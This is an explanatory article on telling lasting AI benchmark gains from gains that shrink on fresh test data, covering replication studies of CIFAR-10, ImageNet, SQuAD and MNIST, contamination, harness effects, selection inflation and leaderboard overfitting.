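# Telling lasting capability gains from benchmark gains that shrink on fresh data

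## What a reported gain consists of and how it can fail to repeat

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. A test item is one task together with its answer or the tests that check an answer. A model attempts every item, the scoring rule marks each attempt, and the score is usually the percentage marked correct. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) compares this to an intelligence test taken by models instead of people, where the score stands for an ability that nobody can observe directly. In MNIST, a simple benchmark, the model has to name the handwritten digit in each small greyscale image. Current benchmarks are much more demanding. For example, DeepSWE, which the research group Epoch AI tracks, has 113 software engineering tasks from 91 open-source code repositories, and a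 purpose-written program checks whether the finished code behaves correctly.

The practice of testing AI systems on unseen data took hold in the late 1980s, when DARPA, the American defence research agency, wanted to know whether the AI projects it paid for were making progress. It published data for building the systems and judged them on data the builders had not seen. Test items should still be kept out of the training data, because a model trained on the answers can score by recall. This is hard to guarantee for language models. They train on huge crawls of the web, and researchers have long put their test sets online for anyone to use, as the computer scientist Moritz Hardt points out in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Some benchmark owners therefore keep a private set of items that they never publish.

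People usually care about more than how a model does on the benchmark items themselves. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, describes benchmarks as proxies for performance in real use. Even generalizing from a score to new items of the same kind requires certain conditions, and Freiesleben and Zezulka set out the standard ones. The items must be independent of the model and drawn independently from one population, and there must be enough of them. Weaker versions of these conditions sometimes suffice, but the error margins are then wider.

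A fresh replication set tests that step directly. It consists of new test items, made by the original benchmark's procedure, that no evaluated model can have seen. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built such sets for two image benchmarks in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They took new photographs from the original sources and gave the labellers the original instructions.

### A falling score and a shrinking lead

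A model's score drop is its score on the original set minus its score on the fresh set. The gain is the newer model's score minus the older model's score on the same set. A score drop doesn't prove that the progress was an illusion, though readers often take it that way. If the new items are a little harder, every score falls, but the newer model may be just as far ahead. In the experiments of Recht and colleagues, scores fell by 3 to 15 points, while the better models on average kept their full leads.

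A stable ranking also doesn't establish that a gain will repeat. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compares models' scores on public and held-out tasks. The two scores differ by 2.7 points on average, and the two rankings nearly agree (a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 means the same order). This agreement is reassuring about which models lead but much less informative about the size of their leads, since a lead can shrink from twelve points to one without changing the order.

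The quantity that matters depends on who is using the benchmark. Developers need the gain to decide which training recipe to adopt. Buyers need it to decide whether to replace one model with another, although *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) adds that a developer choosing a coding agent also cares about cost per solved task and how much supervision the agent needs. Forecasters use past gains to predict future ones, and some people bet on the results. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Nick Heiner describes millions of dollars wagered in prediction markets on the outcomes of a single leaderboard, LM Arena.

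A safety measure that takes effect at a fixed test score, say 70%, depends on the level of the score, so a drop common to all models matters even if every gain holds. Models may also outgrow the tests. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reported in July that this was happening with hacking benchmarks just as an American deadline for new testing standards approached.

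### Splitting the score drop

Recht and colleagues divide the score drop into three parts. Let S be the original test set and S′ the fresh one. Let D be the whole population of possible items from which S came, and D′ the population from which S′ came. Write a(S) for the model's score on the original set, a(D) for the score it would get over the entire population, and so on. Then

a(S) − a(S′) = [a(S) − a(D)] + [a(D) − a(D′)] + [a(D′) − a(S′)]

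or in words:

score drop = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling gap.

This is true by arithmetic, since the intermediate terms cancel. (The original paper works with error rates, so its signs are reversed, and it calls the last term the generalisation gap.)

The adaptivity gap is the amount by which a model's score on the original test set exceeds its expected score on the population the items were drawn from. It arises when the model and the items are not independent. The classic cause is adaptive overfitting, in which developers inflate the score by repeatedly choosing changes based on results from the same test set. Training on the test items is the extreme case. Chance also contributes to the gap, because the original items were only a sample.

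The distribution gap comes from distribution shift, a difference between the old and new items that changes scores without any overfitting. For example, the new photographs might be slightly blurrier. The sampling gap comes from chance in which items were drawn for the fresh set. Its typical size is the standard error, which for a score p on n independent items is √(p(1 − p)/n). A model that scores 80% has a standard error of 4 points on 100 items and 0.4 points on 10,000.

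Testing one model cannot separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap. A drop of 12 points might come entirely from tuning to the original test set or entirely from the new test set being harder. Recht and colleagues therefore tested many models from a decade of research. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the original test set, so if tuning caused the drop, they should lose more.

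### Subtracting one model from another

The same reasoning applies to any pair of models. Write the decomposition once for the newer model and once for the older one, and subtract:

original gain − fresh gain = newer model's score drop − older model's score drop.

The right-hand side is the sum of three differences between the two models, in their adaptivity gaps, their distribution gaps and their sampling gaps. Anything that lowers both models' scores by the same number of points cancels out, so a gain shrinks only when something lowers the newer model's score more than the older model's.

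Gain retention puts this on a common scale. It is the gain on the fresh set divided by the gain on the original set, so that 1 means the gain held in full and 0 means nothing is left of it. Take three invented models, with A the oldest:

| Model | Original set | Fresh set | Score drop | Gain over A, original | Gain over A, fresh | Gain retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 68 | 12 | | | |
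| B | 90 | 79 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 1.1 |
| C | 92 | 74 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 0.5 |

All three scores fall by more than ten points. B keeps its whole gain over A because both lost the same amount. C loses six points more than A, which halves its original gain. C is still better than A, so replacing A with C would not have been a mistake, but the improvement would have been smaller than reported. C also goes from leading B by two points on the original set to trailing it by five on the fresh one.

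The arithmetic does not show why C lost the extra six points. Its developer may have tuned it harder to the original set. The fresh items may contain more of something C is bad at, which is distribution shift and not the developer's fault. On a set of a hundred items, chance alone could account for much of the loss. Recht and colleagues also note that tuning might inflate every model's score by about the same amount, which would not affect the gains and so could not be detected from them.

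There is a further catch in the requirement that both models lose the same number of points. Harder items need not cost everyone equally, even when nobody has overfitted. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which every item has a difficulty and every AI model a skill s, and the expected score is

Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)),

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the difficulties and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1. They offer it as an illustration only. If the fresh items are harder on average and just as varied, every model slides the same distance down the curve, and the curve is flatter near the top. A slide that takes A from 80 to 68 would take B from 90 to about 82 and C from 92 to about 85. Difficulty alone would then have stretched B's lead over A to 14 points. Against that expectation B's 11 looks a little thin, and C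 falls short by 11 points instead of 6. A retention of 1 means that the lead held in points, which is what most users want to know, but it does not prove that the original score was free of inflation.

Retention is also a ratio of two noisy differences, so it is very noisy when the gains are small. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of 552 newly drawn tasks and its predecessor GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%, a gain of 5.3 points with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 8.9. Even if an older set had shown a gain of exactly 5.3 points with no error, the 95% interval for retention would run from about 0.3 to 1.7.

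### Where a gain that does not last comes from

Five sources account for most of the trouble:

- Chance and selection: a lucky run raises a score, and a developer who tries many versions and reports the best one reports some of the luck along with it.
- Faulty scoring: an item with unclear instructions or a wrong answer key can reward a model for something other than the ability in question.
- Contamination: test items or their answers are present in a model's training data, so the model can recall what it should have worked out.
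- Benchmaxxing: a developer optimises a model toward a particular benchmark without training on its test items.
- Tuning of the harness: a developer improves the prompts, tools and control code through which the model attempts the benchmark, and the model gets the credit.

Run-to-run variation and flawed scoring are easy to underrate. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), one model scored 0.733 on 15 tasks and then 0.867 in an identical rerun. The difference is only two tasks, but it would pass for a respectable gain between model generations. *RealSWE* (2026) reports that 93 professional developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, and removed those with poorly specified issues or badly scoped tests, leaving 500.

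Contamination and benchmaxxing are harder to tell apart, since both leave a model better at the benchmark than at the work it is meant to measure. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes them by whether actual test items were in the training data. A developer who writes similar practice problems, tunes to the answer format or guesses what the grader rewards is benchmaxxing. If test items enter the training data, by design or through a careless web crawl, it is contamination, which the paper calls "benchleaking". Contamination can have a large effect on rankings. One recent model drops from first to last of four when it gets no credit for the test items it can recite.

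Soft contamination falls between the two. It is the presence in training data of rewordings or close equivalents of test items, which exact text matching misses. A developer who generates practice problems from a benchmark can easily cause it by accident. Some researchers also use the word benchmaxxing more loosely. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026), a study of speech recognition, applies it to any gain that comes from artefacts of the benchmark instead of better transcription.

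The narrower usage is more helpful for predicting shrinkage. Recalling particular items doesn't help with new ones, so a contaminated model should lose the points it gained from recall when it is tested on a fresh set. Practice in the benchmark's style may still help on fresh items made by the same procedure, because they share that style, and the weakness may then appear only on tasks of a different form. Hardt compares the situation to an exam in which the weaker student has crammed. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) propose giving each model the same short round of extra training for the benchmark before the comparison, which is like letting every student cram. This is meant to equalize the models' preparation so that it contributes little to the gain.

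A fresh replication set can also fail to reveal faulty scoring, since new items made by the old procedure may have the same faults. It can likewise fail to reveal that a gain came from a better harness, which probably helps on new items as well as old ones. The gain then repeats for the combination of model and harness, and disappears only when someone runs both models in the same harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite results on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in its developer's own, a difference of 9.5 points. Six leading models in the standardised harness spanned only 4.9 points. Launch announcements mix scores from different harnesses. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, found Opus 5 at 75.4% on the computer-use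 benchmark OSWorld 2.0 in Anthropic's and Google's tables and at 68.3% in Meta's.

The harness's contribution to this is disputed. Published scores often come from setups that differ in several ways, and few include a rerun of the same setup for comparison. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) includes these reruns and found that, on one set of hard tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same harness. Particular pairings still showed real effects, including a 14-point lead with one model, but the direction varied by model. A gain reported across two different harnesses may therefore be too large or too small, and readers can't tell which from how much the harnesses differ.

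## What earlier replications lead one to expect

By the late 2010s, many machine learning researchers suspected that reuse had made their favourite test sets unreliable. Thousands of papers had reported scores on the same few thousand items, and developers routinely kept whichever change raised the score. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups tested this by building fresh replication sets for benchmarks in image recognition, question answering and digit recognition. Scores usually fell on the fresh items, sometimes by a lot, but the improvements from one model to another mostly remained. The models are now obsolete, but the studies still matter because the researchers knew a good deal about both the items and the models' training data, which is rare today.

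### CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10, published in 2009, contains 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each is a colour photograph, 32 pixels square, from one of ten classes such as frogs, trucks and ships. Experiments on such small images take little compute, so researchers used the dataset constantly, which made it a good place to check whether overuse makes a benchmark less reliable.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, collected about 2,000 new test images from the same source as CIFAR-10. That source, Tiny Images, is a collection of 80 million images filed under search keywords, and it still held many suitable images that CIFAR-10 had not used. Every CIFAR-10 image has an exact duplicate in Tiny Images, so Recht and colleagues could look up its keyword. They took the 25 most common keywords in each class, which cover more than 95% of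 the dataset, and gave the new set the same mix. Matching the keywords was important because a class's name doesn't show which kinds of image it mostly contains. The most common keyword for airplanes is "stealth bomber", so a new set full of airliners would have been a different test.

One researcher picked about 9,000 candidate images, following the instructions given to the original student labellers. A second reviewed them and removed the unclear ones. The team then sampled the final set and removed near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 images. They ran no models on the new images until the set was complete, so the models' mistakes could not influence the choice of images.

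The researchers then tested 30 models. Common VGG and ResNet networks scored about 93% on the original images and about 85% on the new ones. The best model, a Shake-Shake network trained with Cutout, fell from 97.1% to 93.0%, so its lead over a standard ResNet grew from about 4 points to about 8. The best models lost the least accuracy, which is evidence against tuning to the test set as the cause of the drop.

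Recht and colleagues tested several ordinary explanations for the drop, and none accounted for it. The drop was too large to be chance, since the 95% interval for a score on 2,000 images is about 1.2 points either way. About 8% of the original test images were near-duplicates of other CIFAR-10 images, and models classified most of them correctly, but discounting them would lower a score of 93% by only 0.6 points. Retuning a VGG network's settings for the new images recovered half a point. Adding half of the new images to the training data barely improved accuracy on the other half. A network trained to tell old test images from new ones was right at best 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Nine graduate students labelled the images that were hardest for the models in both sets, and on average they did slightly better on the new ones.

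### ImageNet

ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its makers gathered candidates from image searches, including the photo site Flickr, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to confirm the labels. In 2019 Recht and colleagues repeated the process. They searched Flickr for photographs from a similar period, then showed workers grids of 48 images and asked them to select every image that matched the definition of a given class. At least ten people judged each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of them who selected it, a rough measure of how clearly it shows its labeled class. The grids also included original ImageNet images, so the same workers rated old and new images.

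The team then drew three test sets of 10,000 images from the same pool, using three selection rules:

| Version | Selection rule within each class | Average selection frequency | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Same spread of selection frequencies as the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | The ten highest selection frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

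All three versions contain correctly labelled images that most workers recognised, yet the average score is 14 points lower on the hardest version than on the easiest. That is about the same as the gap between the best network in the study and the weakest one newer than AlexNet (2012). An ImageNet score therefore depends heavily on how strictly the test set's creators filtered the photographs.

Recht and colleagues treated MatchedFrequency as the proper replication because its average selection frequency was close to the original images' 0.71. Scores were 11 to 14 points lower on it than on the original test set. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. The order of the models hardly changed, and none of the eight that the paper singles out from more than sixty moved by more than three places.

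### Slopes above 1 and the ceiling

Plotting each model's fresh score against its original score gives nearly a straight line on both benchmarks:

CIFAR-10: fresh score = 1.69 × original score − 72.7

ImageNet: fresh score = 1.11 × original score − 20.2

The 2018 study of CIFAR-10 reported a slope of 1.62. The slope is the number of points gained on the fresh set for each point gained on the original, so it is an average gain retention across all the models. Strong adaptive overfitting would produce a slope below 1, or a curve that flattens at the top because the latest models have stopped improving on fresh items. Slopes of about 1.7 and 1.1 mean that the models gained more on the fresh images than on the original ones.

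Much of this extra gain arises because scores bunch together near 100% and harder items spread them out again. This also explains why CIFAR-10, where most models scored above 90%, has a much steeper line than ImageNet, where the best scored 83%. The CIFAR-10 line cannot hold over the whole scale, since it would give a model that scored 43% on the original images a score of zero on the new ones.

A probit scale undoes the compression. It replaces a score p by Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is again the cumulative normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. Suppose the difficulties of the original items have mean μ₁ and variance σ₁², and those of the fresh items have mean μ₂ and variance σ₂². In the simple model that Recht and colleagues use for illustration, the two scores then satisfy

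Φ⁻¹(fresh score) = u · Φ⁻¹(original score) + v,

with u = √(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1).

Making the items harder on average changes only v. The slope u stays at 1 unless the fresh items vary more or less in difficulty than the old ones. Recht and colleagues found that a straight line fits their data better on this scale than on the ordinary one.

Three CIFAR-10 networks illustrate the difference. The probit figures below follow from the published scores:

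| Network | Original | Fresh | Lead over ResNet in points | Lead over ResNet in probits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | | |
| DARC | 96.6 | 89.5 | 3.1, then 4.3 | 0.31, then 0.21 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1 | 93.0 | 3.6, then 7.8 | 0.38, then 0.43 |

Both newer networks extended their leads in percentage points, but in probits Shake-Shake roughly kept its lead and DARC lost a third of its own. If DARC had dropped as many probits as ResNet did, it would have scored about 91%. It scored lower, but with only 2,000 images, the difference may be due to chance.

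On benchmarks where scores are low, the same effect shrinks gains. If two models score 30% and 40%, and the fresh items are harder by as much as CIFAR-10's were for ResNet, the scores fall to about 16% and 23.5%. The gain then falls from 10 points to 7.5 without any overfitting. An evaluator who sees a retention of 0.75 on a difficult new benchmark should consider this explanation before suspecting the developer.

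### How the matching made ImageNet harder

Recht and colleagues attributed the drops to harder images but could not explain why such careful copying had produced harder images. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of the added difficulty in ImageNet to how Recht's team had matched selection frequencies.

Ten workers give only a rough estimate of an image's true selection frequency, the share of people in general who would select it. The estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but its errors still bias the new set. The original ImageNet images had already passed a filter, so most of them have a high true selection frequency. The Flickr candidates had not, and many of them have a low one. If eight out of ten workers select one image from each source, the Flickr image is more likely to be a mediocre picture whose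 score is too high by chance, and the ImageNet image is more likely to be a clear picture whose score is a little too low. Treating them as equals therefore makes the new images less clear, on average, than the ones they are supposed to match.

Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching coins from two piles, one of coins rigged to always land heads and one of fair coins. After ten flips of each coin, a few of the fair ones will have landed heads every time. They have the same record as the rigged coins, but on average half of their next flips will be tails.

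They also calculate the size of the effect in a simplified case. Suppose that true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution among the Flickr candidates and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet, and that n workers rate each image. Then a share n/(n + α + β) of the new set has ImageNet's distribution, as intended, and the rest has the distribution of the unfiltered candidates. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the new set would in effect be unfiltered. Adding workers reduces that share, but no finite number of workers eliminates it.

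To check the explanation on real images, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers rate every image in the new set and a sample of the old ones. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new. Recht and colleagues had found 71% for the old images and 73% for the new. The later study screened its workers more strictly, which probably raised both figures, but the bias also appears in the earlier study's data. When Engstrom and colleagues rebuilt the new set using five ratings per image instead of ten, the score drop widened from 12 points to 14, as expected if noise in the ratings was responsible.

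They then reweighted the new images so that their selection frequencies matched the original set's, and estimated what each model would have scored. Using the 40 ratings without correcting for noise cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7, but 40 ratings are still noisy, so some bias remained. The jackknife, which estimates bias by leaving out one rating at a time, reduced the drop to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true selection frequencies reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. By the last estimate, the matching procedure caused about 70% of the original drop.

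Even the remaining 3.6 points may not be overfitting. The correction does not account for some workers selecting images more freely than others. Also, two groups of workers, years apart and perhaps with different standards, had approved the original images, while only one group had approved the new ones. Engstrom and colleagues could not determine how much of the remaining gap came from overfitting and how much from ordinary distribution shift.

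The correction also lowered the slope, from 1.13 on their models to 1.01 (±0.09). ImageNet gains therefore held on fresh images but did not clearly grow. This weakens one argument in the earlier study, that a slope above 1 is the opposite of what overfitting produces. But it doesn't suggest heavy overfitting, because even at a slope of 0.92, the bottom of the interval, the average gain would have shrunk by only 8%.

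### Questions and digits

Image recognition might have been a special case, although a study of competitions on the platform Kaggle had suggested the same. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) studied SQuAD, a 2016 benchmark in which a model reads a Wikipedia passage and answers a question with a phrase from it. The usual score is F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer. Developers had to upload their models to have them scored, so Miller and colleagues could run more than 100 of them exactly as submitted.

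Miller and colleagues collected 7,938 new SQuAD questions on 48 Wikipedia articles from the original list, using the text as it stood in mid-2016 and nearly the same instructions to the crowdworkers who wrote the questions. Scores fell by 1.5 points on average. Miller and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of adaptive overfitting, and the line relating new scores to original scores does not flatten at the top. Its slope is 0.92, however, which means that gains shrank slightly. XLNet, the best model, lost 2.7 points and a version of the older BiDAF lost 0.7, which cut XLNet's lead from 17.9 points to 15.8. This shrinkage may have a cause other than overfitting. The researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, and they also scored 2.7 points lower on the new ones. If some of the new questions have debatable reference answers, these would lower the best answerers'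 scores most, because weaker models would have missed many of them anyway.

SQuAD also shows that training on public test items affects such a comparison much more than tuning against them does. Its makers kept the test set private but published a second set, the development set, with its answers. Developers used the development set heavily for years to choose between versions of their models, yet scores on the two sets agree closely for all but three models, which had trained on the development set.

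Miller and colleagues used the same procedure to build tests from three other kinds of text. Average scores fell by 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon product reviews, while the human answerers lost at most 3.0. The slopes were 1.02, 1.19 and 1.36. Individual models sometimes fell far from the line, so even with slopes this high, a benchmark can mislead about a particular pair of models. XLNet led one tuned version of BERT, a widely used language model, by 1.8 points on the original test but trailed it by 0.8 on the Amazon reviews. A close variant of XLNet doubled its lead over the same BERT model, from 1.6 points to 3.2.

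None of these replications could guarantee that the new items were as easy as the old ones. A replication of the digits benchmark MNIST came closer. MNIST's makers had prepared 60,000 test digits in the early 1990s, released only 10,000 of them and lost the rest. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed the missing 50,000 from MNIST's source archive of handwriting. No developer could have tuned a model to these digits, and they needed no new labelling. To check their method, Yadav and Bottou also reconstructed the 10,000 published digits. The classic network LeNet-5 made errors on 0.81% of these reconstructions and 0.82% of the originals.

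LeNet-5's error rate on the lost digits was 1.08%. The best model's error rate rose from 0.24% on the published digits to 0.32% on the lost ones, so its lead over LeNet-5 grew from 0.58 points to 0.76. The models ranked nearly the same on both sets, except where their scores were very close. VGG-11 beat ResNet-18 by 0.04 points on the published digits and lost by 0.02 on the lost ones, but chance could easily explain both differences. Yadav and Bottou read the slightly higher error rates as a sign that reuse of the published digits had made the models look a little better than they were. However, the published digits were not a random sample, since 48 census employees wrote nearly half of them, so part of the increase may come from the mix of handwriting.

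Yadav and Bottou also explain why comparisons between models stay reliable longer than the scores do. When two models take the same test, the items that both get right or both get wrong cancel out, so only the items on which they disagree add noise to the difference. Suppose one model misreads 200 of 10,000 digits and another misreads 170, with 40 digits misread only by the first and 10 only by the second. Yadav and Bottou calculate that this 0.3-point gain would remain statistically significant even if it were one of about 4,500 such comparisons on the same test set. By contrast, the margin of error on the first model's 2% error rate would already be half a point after only 50 experiments.

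Side by side, the results form a pattern that none of the studies could show alone:

| Benchmark and fresh set | Average score drop | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, new Wikipedia questions | 1.5 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet, after Engstrom and colleagues' correction | 3.6 | 1.01 |
| SQuAD, New York Times | 3.8 | 1.02 |
| ImageNet, as first published | 11.8 | 1.11 |
| SQuAD, Reddit | 14.0 | 1.19 |
| SQuAD, Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 1.36 |

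The slope rises with the drop in every row except CIFAR-10, whose slope is steeper than its drops of 3 to 15 points would suggest, but whose scores were also closest to the ceiling. The high slopes therefore seem to reflect hard items more than unusually durable progress. Where the fresh items were about as difficult as the old ones, gain retention was between 0.9 and 1.0, and that range is a better starting expectation than 1.1 or 1.7.

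### Rankings, scores and models trained on the web

Moritz Hardt draws a more cautious lesson from this history in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He argues that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another to a surprising degree, while scores do not, even between similar datasets. Rankings are therefore the main thing benchmarks can establish. He still calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) presents him in October as believing that they are fundamentally broken but fixable.

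*ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) describes a harsher test than a replication. Salaudeen and Hardt used noisy images from the web to build a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately as different from it as possible. They retrained the main network designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. This is strong evidence that the designs themselves had improved, but weaker evidence about a finished model, which a buyer has to use as it is.

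A ranking also leaves out the size of the lead. Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* recommends asking which property of a benchmark survives: the ordering, the level, or the construct (the ability the test is supposed to measure). A gain carries more information than the ordering but less than the level. The slopes from the image and question-answering studies are evidence that gains can be trusted as well as rankings, at least for the models of that time.

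Hardt doubts that even rankings are as dependable for current language models, and several conditions behind the older results have changed. The older test sets usually had thousands of items. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, so a score near 50% has a standard error of almost 5 points, which would have hidden many of the gains discussed here. Each older benchmark also tested one task, while many current ones combine scores from many tasks into one ranking. Hardt points out that adding weak models to such a ranking can change the order at the top.

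In earlier replications, people could also check the answers. Two researchers could label frogs and trucks for a new CIFAR-10, but fewer people can write and mark problems that challenge the best current models. Models can judge answers instead, but imperfectly, because they tend to favour their own. Hardt reports that when the models under test are at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction for this bias helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

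The most important change is in the training data. ImageNet-era developers mostly trained similar networks by similar methods on one fixed training set. Recht and colleagues suggest that this may have kept benchmark scores reliable, since it left few models whose test scores could differ much from their true ability. Language model developers also choose the training data, so they have many more ways to raise one score without improving the underlying ability. Test items can also get into the training data by accident. When they do, the three SQuAD models that trained on the development set are a better precedent than the hundred or so that did not. A retention of 0.9 to 1.0 is a fair starting point when there is good evidence that the test items stayed out of the training data. Without that evidence, the older replications give little reason to expect retention that high.

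## Checking for chance, selection and repeated use of the test

The older replications averaged results over many models and thousands of test items. A single announced gain, measured on a few hundred items, can shrink far more than those averages suggest, because part of it may have been luck. How much luck to allow for depends on the number of items, the number of versions the developer tried and how heavily developers have already used the test. The number of items is usually public, but an evaluator often has to ask about the other two.

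### The standard error of a gain

If a model solves 80% of 500 items, its score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 points, and the 95% interval runs about 3.5 points either way. When two models take separate tests, their errors combine as

standard error of the gain = √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

Suppose the newer model scores 83% and the older one 80%, each on a different set of 500 items. The 3-point gain has a standard error of 2.5 points, so it is only 1.2 standard errors from zero. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in five.

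Usually both models attempt the same items, and then only their disagreements add noise, as in the MNIST comparisons. Let b be the share of items that only the newer model solves and c the share that only the older one solves. The gain is b − c, and its standard error is

√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n).

If b is 6% and c is 3%, the gain is again 3 points, but its standard error falls to 1.3 points. That puts the gain 2.2 standard errors from zero, which is fairly convincing. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 30% of the items, and the standard error would be 2.5 points again. The paired calculation requires item-by-item results, or at least b and c. A reader who has only the two scores has to use the unpaired standard error, which is usually too large.

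Language models can also answer the same item differently from one run to the next. Suppose a model always solves 70% of the 500 items, never solves 10%, and solves each of the remaining 20% half the time. Its average score is 80%, and a single run has the usual standard error of 1.8 points. Averaging five runs lowers this only to 1.5, and further runs barely help, because they reduce the random variation in the model's answers but not the variation due to the choice of test items. Comparing single runs is still risky, since two runs of this model on the same items would differ by a point or more about half the time.

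### The best of ten equal variants

Developers often finish with several candidate versions of a model and publish the one that scores best. Suppose ten variants each have a true score of 80% and are tested on 500 items. Chance gives each measured score a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring variant should score about 1.54 × 1.8 = 2.8 points too high through selection alone.

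Variants of one model tend to fail on the same items, however, so their errors are correlated. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, the inflation shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75 it is half as large:

| Variants tried | Inflation in standard errors | Points, independent errors | Points, correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
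| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.5 | 2.2 |

The first few variants cause most of the inflation. A hundred variants inflate the score less than twice as much as ten.

If the developer selected the older model's score in the same way, the two inflations roughly cancel, but if the older score comes from a single version, the gain includes all of the inflation. A reported gain of 5 points that includes 2.8 points from selection would shrink to about 2.2 points on fresh items, a gain retention of roughly 0.45. Selection can therefore lower retention far below the 0.9 to 1.0 of the older replications, even without contamination.

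Real variants are seldom exactly equal, so selecting among them does some good. If their true scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the same as the standard error, the top scorer of ten will score about 3.9 points above the average variant, and on average half of that lead is real. Choosing the top scorer is still sensible in this case, but it is a mistake to publish the score used to choose it.

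### Why repeated use can spoil a test

The calculation so far assumes that the developer fixed all the variants before seeing any scores. Under that assumption, a test can support many comparisons. For a test with n items, a standard bound puts the probability that at least one of k scores is off by more than ε at no more than 2k·exp(−2ε²n). With 10,000 items, there is at least a 95% chance that a single score is within 1.4 percentage points of its true value. The same confidence holds for a margin of 2.3 points across a thousand scores, or 3.0 points across a million.

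The guarantee fails once developers use earlier scores to design later models. Building on work on adaptive queries by Dwork and colleagues from the same year, Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrated the problem in *The Ladder* with an attack on a competition leaderboard. On a test of yes-or-no questions, the attacker submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and then answers each question by majority vote among those. Each kept submission matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 500 questions and 500 random submissions, the final vote should get about 71% of those questions right, but still only 50% of fresh ones.

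Keeping the test answers private does not prevent this attack, because the attacker never sees them anyway. By 2024 the organisers of ARC Prize, a competition in abstract reasoning, had reported about 10,000 scores on one private set of 100 tasks. They acknowledged the risk of overfitting, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026).

Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard rule, the Ladder, that limits the leak. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a margin of one point, it can show at most about a hundred improvements, however many models people submit, so it reveals little about the hidden answers. The worst-case error grows only with the cube root of a logarithm, compared with the square root of the number of submissions under an ordinary leaderboard.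 *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a weakness in the Ladder that allows severe overfitting when the test has few items.

Ordinary research might be safer than the theory implies, because researchers who ignore small differences and build only on convincing improvements behave much as if they were following the Ladder rule.

### What happened in 120 competitions

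Kaggle randomly divides each competition's test set into a public and a private part. Participants submit predictions for all the items but see only their public score until the competition ends. Because the split is random, the two parts differ in difficulty only by chance, which removes the distribution shift that complicated the ImageNet replication. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

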